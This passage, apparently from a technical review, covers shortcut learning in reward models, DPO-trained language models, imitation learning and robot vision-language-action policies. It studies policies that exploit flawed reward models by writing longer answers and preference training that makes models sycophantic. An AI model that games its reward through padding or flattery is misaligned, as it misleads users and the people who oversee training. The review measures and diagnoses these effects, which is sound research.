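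If a careful reviewer finds two responses equal but one would impress a hurried reader more, training on the tie reduces reliance on whatever impresses hurried readers, but not on features that also mislead the careful reviewer. Tie training therefore addresses shortcuts learned from good labels more than it addresses bad labels.

Imperfect ties also penalise the core features, because their random labels ignore real differences in quality. This matters little if those differences are small. In a linear test by Moya and colleagues, the core variance in the ties was 0.1 and the shortcut variance 5, and the shortcut weights still shrank about as much as predicted. They regard building ties at scale and choosing which to add as open problems, and they have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

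### Which preferences a model learns first

Even without shortcuts, DPO can learn some preferences much sooner than others. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained Llama-2-7B to say whether it would make statements that express a given trait or belief. Each trait or belief had 500 statements for which the preferred answer was "Yes" and 500 for which it was "No". Training changed only the final layer, which converts the hidden state into word probabilities, so this is the linear case, with features fixed by pretraining.

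They call a preference more distinguishable if the average hidden states for the "Yes" and "No" statements are further apart. Agreeableness, for instance, was more distinguishable than belief in total utilitarianism. When they trained on five behaviours separately, the loss fell faster and the weights changed faster for the more distinguishable ones. Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the weights can move, and this limit is higher for more distinguishable preferences. The limit shows that the weights must move slowly when a preference is less distinguishable, but the evidence that they move quickly for other preferences comes from the experiments.

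They calculated the first step exactly for several behaviours trained together. Let b_i be the average hidden state for behaviour i's "Yes" statements minus that for its "No" statements. The first step moves the weights along b̄, the average of all the b_i, and behaviour i benefits in proportion to b̄ · b_i. If two behaviours have b's of length 3 and 1 at right angles, they benefit in the ratio 9 to 1, as in the first worked example and for the same reason. If the angle is 120 degrees instead, b̄ · b_i is negative for the weaker behaviour, so the first step makes it worse.

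Im and Li then trained pairs of behaviours together. The loss fell faster for the behaviour with the higher priority by this measure, and the difference was larger when the priorities were further apart. They warn that a model trained with DPO may learn less distinguishable preferences later, even when those preferences matter more.

This differs slightly from a strong feature crowding out a weak one, because the two behaviours have different training statements and learning one does not directly remove the error on the other's examples. If their directions don't conflict, the slower behaviour should catch up with enough training. But developers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data, so a preference that is still developing stays weak.

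### Comparing three training methods

Other ways of training a language model on human judgements may be more or less susceptible to shortcuts than DPO. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses, and with KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. The experiments used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights.

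They built two versions of each of nine datasets, one with an artificial pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. In some datasets, the pattern was an irrelevant date or word in the preferred answers. In others, it was a restriction on the data, such as including only mathematics problems with answers between 1 and 5. The table shows percentage accuracy on a broader range of test questions, averaged over the three models, first with 10% of examples affected and then with 90%.

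| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, extra word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a text, extra word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a text, extra date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text, answer late in passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
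| Questions on a text, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing with a tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two writing tasks, most scores were close to zero with either amount of contamination.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task. DPO and KTO scored higher in mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning scored higher on questions about a text. But these differences were already present at 10% contamination, so they are weak evidence about shortcuts. The change in score from 10% to 90% contamination is better evidence, and for the added words and dates it was at most about two and a half points under any method.

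The large drops in accuracy came from restricted data. When every preferred response was "no answer", supervised fine-tuning taught the models to copy it, and their accuracy fell by 36 points. With DPO, accuracy fell by less than three points. The vanishing error may be one reason for the difference. Once DPO has separated the preferred response from the rejected one, further training does little to make "no answer" more likely, while supervised fine-tuning keeps increasing its probability.

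A simpler explanation is that DPO may have changed the models too little for them to learn either the task or the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas DPO made one pass at 0.000003. The results table doesn't include the models' scores before this training, which would help distinguish robustness to the pattern from a lack of learning.

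The small effects of added words and dates are also weak evidence that the models ignored them, because the tests measured whether answers were correct. A model that has learned to insert an unnecessary date can still answer correctly. Detecting this shortcut would require counting the dates in the model's answers or asking it to compare a wrong answer that contains a date with a correct answer that does not.

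## Measurements on reward models trained on real preferences

Nobody controls the features in the comparisons that developers collect from people or generate with language models. If a reward model trained on such data scores longer or more agreeable answers higher, the annotators may have liked length or agreeableness itself, or these features may only accompany quality. Training may also have given the features more weight than their predictive value justifies, and only this excess weight could come from undertraining other features. A correlation between reward and a feature fits all of these explanations, so a study has to hold something else fixed to separate them, such as the labels or the content of the answers.

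### Length in the reward model

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labeled using upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs written by a language model, which was instructed to be unhelpful when writing the worse response. To measure how much the reward models relied on length, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and correlated length with reward. They then trained policies against the reward models.

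| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before policy training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after policy training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the policy's reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

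Length predicts the labels weakly but correlates strongly with reward. The correlation reflects length's share of the variation in reward, so it depends on what else the model has learned as well as on the weight it gives length. A model that used only length would have a correlation of 1 even if it gave length exactly the weight the labels justified, so a strong correlation alone doesn't show overweighting.

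The accuracies allow a rough estimate of how strongly the best possible score would correlate with length. When two normally distributed quantities have correlation ρ, their signs agree with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. On WebGPT, length's 55.7% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.178 with the underlying preference, and the model's 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.354 between reward and preference. The best possible score's correlation with length would be 0.178 divided by its correlation with preference. Since that score is at least as accurate as the trained model's, its correlation with preference is at least 0.354, and its correlation with length is at most 0.178/0.354 = 0.50. The limit is also about 0.50 on the other two datasets.

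By this standard, the WebGPT and RLCD models overweight length (0.72 and 0.67), while the Stack model is close to the limit (0.55). The estimate is only suggestive, because the correlations were measured on sampled responses and the accuracies on the datasets' own pairs, where lengths may vary differently. Annotators' taste cannot explain the RLCD result, because no annotator chose between the responses.

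Singhal and colleagues also tracked the margin of each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer response higher. They suggest that reward models may over-rely on a small set of easy, length-biased examples. But a correctly weighted model would show the same pattern if length were the strongest feature it could detect, because only large differences in length would then produce large margins.

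### Retraining without the length cue

Changing the data and retraining tests the explanations more directly. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. In another version, they kept the original pairs and added new ones that marked a prompt's own rejected response as preferred over a chosen response to a different prompt. The table gives accuracy, with the correlation between reward and length in brackets.

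| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

If length had been crowding out better features, balancing the data by length should have let the weights on those features grow. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so either too few pairs remained or the model could learn little from them without length as a cue. The results on Stack fit the prediction better. A policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before policy training, and simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the judges preferred the balanced model's policy 44% of the time.

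Balancing barely changed the RLCD correlation, although length no longer predicted the label. The correlation probably remains because the model rewards content, rather than because it puts weight on length itself. RLCD responses average only 45 tokens, so a longer one probably has more content, and a model that rewards content will also favour length.

The mismatched pairs affect a different part of the reward. A reward can be split into a prompt-free part, which a response would get after any prompt, and a part that depends on how well it answers this one. Length belongs to the prompt-free part. In a mismatched pair, the off-topic response is usually longer, because chosen responses tend to be longer, so the model has to use the prompt to rank the pair correctly. On WebGPT, adding these pairs halved the correlation with length and raised accuracy by a point. If the model had been using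 length optimally, its accuracy should have fallen, so this is some of the better evidence that reward models overweight length, although the correlation would also fall if the model learned more about relevance while its weight on length stayed the same.

### From the reward model into the policy

On WebGPT, picking the longer answer matched people's choices only 55.7% of the time, yet policy training more than doubled the length of answers. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

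Length's share of the reward gain is larger than expected from the reward model's correlation with length. The best policy under a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and rescales. If reward and length are jointly normal, length's share of the reward gain is the square of their correlation, which gives 52% on WebGPT, 30% on Stack and 45% on RLCD. The measured shares were 98%, 47% and 73%.

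The formula assumes a fully optimised policy, whereas real training reinforces whatever improvements turn up in sampled responses. Improvements from extra length can turn up in almost any sample, but those from a better argument are much rarer. That would make length more available to the policy than it was to the reward model, although departures from normality could also explain part of the difference.

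Interventions on policy training support the same conclusion. Tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers only 45% of the time. Directly penalizing length prevented reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on closeness to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting ones 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. The judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain these win rates. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave 141 tokens but a win rate of only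 48%.

### Several shortcuts at once

Reward models may depend on tone, formatting and flattery as well as length. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) introduced PRISM, a training method that penalises several such features together. They measured length and vocabulary by rule and had GPT-4o rate responses for other attributes, including sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). PRISM changes the usual loss by requiring a slightly larger margin on pairs whose shortcut features are similar, and by adding a penalty on the squared correlation between reward and each feature. The coefficient on the extra margin never exceeds 0.1, so the margin raises the error on any pair by at most about 10%.

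Ye and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. It scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With ordinary training, the same base model averaged 84.7 across the category scores they list. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 86.4 to 93.1. They also report that correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell to near zero on a second benchmark, RM-Bench.

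Accuracy on RM-Bench is harder to reconcile with that. The benchmark varies the style of answers separately from their correctness. In its easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones the wrong answer does. A model that ignored style would score about the same on both. The table also includes a second method called DynaCF and a widely used model, Skywork-Reward, that was trained on different data.

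| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1-8B) | 89.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6 | 46.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 36.0 |

PRISM's accuracy falls by 44 points when style favours the wrong answer, so the model still relies heavily on style. Formatting, which was not among the three correlations, may be responsible. A correlation computed over all prompts can also be near zero even if rewards track length among the answers to each prompt. A low correlation is weak evidence when training has penalised that correlation.

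PRISM also can't distinguish shortcuts from valid features. The attributes GPT-4o rated included creativity and helpfulness. If the penalty covered these too, it penalized the reward for tracking helpfulness.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on shortcuts in *DynaCF* by editing responses. They trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons. Before training, they made plainer versions of the chosen responses by removing formatting, filler, repeated sentences and confident phrasing. During training, they repeatedly checked how far the margin moved when a plainer version replaced the original, and whether the preference flipped. They gave more sensitive pairs less weight in the loss, down to a tenth of the normal weight.

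The edits leave the content mostly intact, so a change in margin is evidence that the model responds to presentation itself and not to quality that accompanies it. But the edits are imperfect (for ordinary chat, a version could share as little as 55% of its tokens with the original), and they don't show whether the annotators liked good presentation. The smaller model's score on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 41.3 to 50.0, which shows that the model could learn more about correctness from the same labels. This is consistent with overweighting, though most of the gap between easy and hard comparisons remained.

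Reweighting with sensitivity scores computed once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard comparisons to 38.5, below ordinary training. Reweighting therefore helps only when it targets the pairs on which the current model is relying on presentation. Weight decay was zero in all these runs, so an explicit penalty on weights did not produce the reliance. However, training made a single pass through the data and updated only a small set of added weights, which also limits what it can change.

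### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing a bias from a reward can lead the policy to exploit a correlated feature instead. They call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a fixed Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty of λ from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8.

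As the penalty rose to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, dropped from 0.56 to 0.41, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Stated confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

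Competition between features can't explain this result, because the reward model was fixed and its weight on confidence could not have grown. The result resembles the two-feature example, where x₂ got a much larger weight when the model trained without x₁, but that effect requires retraining. The paper's formal version of a mitigation also involves no retraining. It subtracts the length term from an existing reward, which provably leaves the reward's measured reliance on every other feature unchanged.

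A simpler mechanism is enough. Under the normal approximation used above for policy training, a penalty λ on length changes the average of any other feature by

−λ · Cov(feature, length)/β,

where Cov is the covariance across the starting policy's responses to a prompt. Hedging takes words, so confident answers tend to be shorter, and a penalty on length will raise confidence even if the reward model gives confidence no weight at all. The runs without a penalty support this reading, since the reward model on its own did not raise confidence. Training with the length penalty alone and no reward model would be a direct test.

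Sounding confident doesn't make an answer wrong, so the lower accuracy needs a further explanation. Short answers may leave the policy less room to reason its way to a fact, or a large penalty may have pushed the policy too far from its starting point. Neither explanation would involve a second shortcut in the reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar link between length and sycophancy. They examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. Penalising length could therefore make a policy more sycophantic according to the formula, but their runs showed no significant change in how often the policy gave way to users.

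They also give a more general warning that does not depend on the mechanism. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward is known. The proof shows that, with the same responses and reward model, changing only the starting policy can produce each of these outcomes. Measuring the policy's outputs before and after the correction does distinguish them. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but researchers rarely make those measurements. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

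They also retested a published correction for length. When they pooled all responses to one set of prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of those four, the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

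These results leave open whether substitution also occurs when a reward model is retrained. If features compete during training, it should, and core features should gain weight along with the remaining shortcuts. Testing this would require balancing the data for one shortcut, retraining, and measuring reliance on all the others. Singhal and colleagues took the first two steps but tracked only length.

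### Implicit reward models and surface wording

A policy trained with DPO defines an implicit reward model, in which a response's reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares this with an explicit reward model, which applies a linear head to the hidden state at the end of the response. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same comparisons and loss, so any difference between them must come from how they compute the reward rather than from annotators' tastes or correlations in the data.

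The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The UltraFeedback dataset contains general chat comparisons, and the RewardMATH dataset contains mathematical solutions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
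| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models rely more on the particular words in a response than explicit ones do. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. The implicit models had learned the preference for the original wording but reversed it on the new wording.

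In the simple case of one-word responses and fixed hidden states, an implicit reward model's probability for each word depends on that word's own row of weights. When training compares two words after the same prompt, the other terms cancel and only those two rows change. The difference in reward between two words that never appeared in training therefore stays at zero, and accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model instead updates weights shared by all responses, so a new response gets a higher reward if its hidden state resembles that of a preferred one.

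Razin and colleagues tested the rival explanation that an implicit model does worse because it must also learn to generate good responses. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, slightly better than the explicit one, but generated no correct routes.

This is the cleanest separation of training from data in any of these studies, but it isolates availability. Wording is easier for an implicit model to use, and the experiments don't show that it deprived other features of learning signal. Explicit models also lose their advantage, or do worse than implicit ones, when the subject changes and not just the wording.

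### Sycophantic agreement from neutral data

Annotators may contribute to sycophancy by preferring responses that tell them they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this on three sets of human comparisons, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The data therefore show some preference for agreement, but much of it may be a preference for correct responses.

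*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO can make a policy sycophantic even when the comparisons contain no blatant examples of sycophancy. When users in the data prompted the model to change its answer, they were typically pointing out facts it had missed. A language model rated every response for agreement, and chosen and rejected responses scored almost the same, with an average difference of −0.010. The paper concludes that the policy was not learning a general preference for agreement from how often agreement appeared in the chosen responses, and suggests that the signal is spread thinly over many pairs.

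Labels can contain a preference for agreement even when chosen and rejected responses agree with the user equally on average. Suppose better answers more often correct the user, so that differences in quality and agreement have a correlation of −0.3 across pairs. Suppose also that each difference has an average square of 1, and that chosen responses are better by 0.4 on average but equal in agreement. The linearised DPO formula then gives quality a weight of 0.88 and agreement a weight of 0.26. Between two equally good answers, the more agreeable one is more likely to be chosen, but the average difference in agreement is zero because chosen responses are also better, and better answers more often correct the user. Comparing agreement within pairs of equal quality, which tie training also uses, would show whether this happened.

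Sycophancy may be partly a general tendency to give too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also revise their answers towards positions attributed to other sources, especially sources presented as more reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. If so, counting agreeable responses in preference data measures the wrong feature, and balancing the data for agreement may leave much of the behaviour in place.

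## Shortcuts in robot, game and language-model policies

Pomerleau's steering network, which followed the ditch instead of the road, and the DPO-trained model that chose hotels by features unrelated to their value were both policies. Crowding out is one possible cause of such behaviour, but several others would produce the same failure when the test data differ from the training data, even if training gave every feature the right weight.

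Two goals may lead to the same actions in every recorded situation, so the training data can't distinguish them. A policy's actions also change what it observes next, so a feature that predicted an expert's actions may become useless once the policy is in control. A policy that learns by trial and error may explore too little and never encounter the situations that would correct it. The reward may also be wrong, as when a policy exploits a flawed reward model.

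These causes can combine with crowding out. If two goals fit the data equally well, a policy could pursue the wrong one, but something about training must still explain why it did. Evidence for crowding out therefore has to show that the policy would have learned the core feature if the shortcut had been absent, or that it relies on the shortcut more than the best policy for the same data would.

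### Copying the previous action

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a model learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. This is discriminative training with actions as labels. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a model more information can make it a worse policy. In the paper's example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's actions very well. When the model itself drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

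The experiments used MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy also saw the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the symbol was left out. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The rewards of policies that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one that didn't, but it also earned a lower reward.

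De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

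Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the problem, because the expert produced them too. Suppose the expert's action matches the previous one 95% of the time, and the model's reading of the road indicates the right action 90% of the time, with independent errors. The best classifier gives the previous action a weight of log 19 = 2.9 and the road a weight of log 9 = 2.2, so it repeats the previous action whenever they disagree. It scores 95% on held-out data, but when it drives the car, the previous action is its own, so it repeats its first action forever. The weights are correct for the expert's data, so the failure comes entirely from this feedback.

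Crowding out probably also contributes in the benchmark tasks. The car's position and velocity are enough to solve MountainCar, and policies that never saw the previous action learned to solve it from the same demonstrations. If an easy feature removes most of the error early in training, a policy should need more data to learn the rest, as happened on some of the tasks.

The proposed remedy first trains one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it learns a policy for every subset of the input variables. The right subset can't be identified from the demonstrations, so the method then runs some of these policies and uses their rewards to estimate how much each variable helps or hurts. On MountainCar and Hopper, it came close to the unconfounded policies after tens of episodes. Random masking alone, with every input restored at the end, helped much less. The network could therefore learn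 a policy from the core features, but selecting that policy required evidence from outside the demonstrations.

A shortcut is easier to correct when we know what it is in advance. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that learn to repeat the previous action, which it calls the copycat problem. Because the previous action is known to be the nuisance variable, its method can train policies from recorded demonstrations alone.

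### Camera angles that give away the task

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers often train VLAs on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on this collection. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task that appears in a different part of the collection.

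They attribute this to the way the collection is divided. Each laboratory filmed a few tasks from a few viewpoints, so the viewpoint gives away the task. To measure the link, let u be a factor that matters, such as the target object, and v one that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Combine two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of either factor, and let the factors be independent within each. The normalised mutual information between u and v, which is 0 for unrelated factors and 1 when each determines the other, is

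4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. With one object and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common objects and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is 1/3.

This fall is due only to the normalisation. The mutual information stays at exactly one bit, because each viewpoint still occurs in only one sub-dataset. Diversity of this kind can still make the shortcut harder to learn, since the policy has to recognise more viewpoints.

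Overlap between sub-datasets reduces the information, but not always to zero. A second proposition implies that u and v are unrelated whenever both sub-datasets contain every value, which is too strong. Suppose the left-hand camera and the banana each appear in 90% of the first sub-dataset and 10% of the second, and the right-hand camera and the watermelon make up the rest. Then 82% of the combined data pairs the left camera with the banana or the right camera with the watermelon. To remove the shortcut, each value has to occur at the same rate in both sub-datasets.

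Xing and colleagues tested their account in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Each of two sub-datasets paired a range of viewpoints with its own object positions, and the shifted test swapped the pairings. They trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which is vision-only; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model (VLA); and π0, a VLA already pretrained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcut reliance in all three. More varied object positions helped the two VLAs but not the vision-only policy. Variety did harm when it created new pairings, as when raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, with a separate one for each task, cut MiniVLA's success on the shifted test to zero.

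The same thing happened on a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed by a different camera, then swapped the cameras. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (a clear shortcut).

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
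| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object doesn't break either of the original pairings. A policy could still fit all the demonstrations by following the instruction for the third object and the camera for the other two. Following the instruction throughout is a simpler rule, and the policy learned something close to it. More than one rule fit the data both before and after the third object was added, so the extra demonstrations must have worked by changing which rule was easier to learn.

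A linear analysis in the same paper comes closest to showing crowding out. It applies the availability effect from the two-feature example to the distance between sub-datasets. The further apart the sub-datasets' values of a factor are, the larger the first training step for that factor's weight. In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, so the images should gain weight first. The calculation covers only that first step. The viewpoint experiments agree with it, but moving two viewpoints apart also makes them easier to distinguish, so scale may not be the only reason for the results.

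### Robots that ignore the instruction

Many VLAs succeed at a task without using the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy trained on images alone with one that also received instructions. The table shows their success rates in per cent. RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks, and the other benchmarks are parts of LIBERO.

| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
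|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In LIBERO Goal, the same scene goes with several tasks, so a policy has to use the instruction. In the other three parts of LIBERO, each scene has one task. An information bound explains the difference:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene).

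The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action once the scene is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. If the scene determines the instruction, both are zero and using the instruction cannot lower the training loss. A policy that follows the instruction and one that does the scene's usual task then fit the data equally well. The high score on LIBERO Goal also shows that the network can learn to use instructions when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

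When the instruction changes in a familiar scene, robot policies often still perform the task they learned there. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave trained policies new but feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task in 78.6%. The best policy, π0.5, completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the original task in 60.9%. In one group of scenes, the researchers then removed the object used in the original task. Average success at the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%.

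The policies had the same weights in both tests, so they had learned to respond to the instruction, but the familiar object often outweighed it, as the backgrounds did in the bird images. Even with the object removed, the policies succeeded only 40% of the time. The remaining failures could be due to undertrained responses to language or to the unfamiliar movements that the new tasks required.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found similar behaviour on physical robots. When they asked for a different visible object, π0.5 completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the requested one in 5.8%. For another VLA, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. These policies do respond to language in some ways. In LIBERO Goal, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. Probes could also recover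 the requested object from the policies' hidden layers, but the object's name is in the input, so this shows only that the layers had not discarded that information.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies use an object's position in the image by swapping the requested object with another one. Five of six VLAs went almost exclusively to where the requested object had been in training, while π0.5 reached the object in 42 of 200 episodes. When the researchers left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other VLAs still went to the location for the scene's usual task. Two versions of π0, and π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, so they used the instruction mainly to retrieve a location.

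In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement by two routes. In the first, the image representation picks out the named object and the movement follows it. The second runs directly from the words to the movement. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted reaches to the moved object, excluding those that a memorised location could explain. The count was 29 of 200 with both routes open, 0 with the image route blocked and 64 with the direct route blocked. With the direct route blocked in the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

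So π0.5 has a core route that would be enough for the training scenes, but the shortcut usually overrides it. π0 never reached for the moved object when either route was blocked, and its attention had already stopped following moved objects before LIBERO training. It therefore seems to have lost a core feature that π0.5 has kept but underuses. Strengthening the image route and removing the direct one during use, without retraining, raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a set of moved-object tasks.

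This is some of the best evidence for crowding out in a policy, but blocking a route in a trained network shows only how the routes compete, not whether one kept the other from developing. Training with the direct route blocked from the start would test that. The π0.5 results also look different from those of Jiang and colleagues, whose policy kept going to the scene's original object. An arm that heads for a remembered location picks up whatever is there now, so counting which objects it picks up may not distinguish the two shortcuts.

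Other failures to follow instructions have more ordinary explanations:

- With an empty instruction, the robot moved in every episode under all six policies that Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested, and five of the policies often completed a task nobody had specified. Demonstrations nearly always show a robot doing something, so a policy may have had no examples of staying still. Fine-tuning on such examples stopped it from completing tasks without a real instruction, but did not reliably keep it still.
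- *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that policies often keep approaching the original target after the task has become impossible, which could have a similar cause.
- VLAs also often fail to follow instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grasp an object. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that training data are responsible, because one instruction usually names the task for a whole episode while the movements keep changing.
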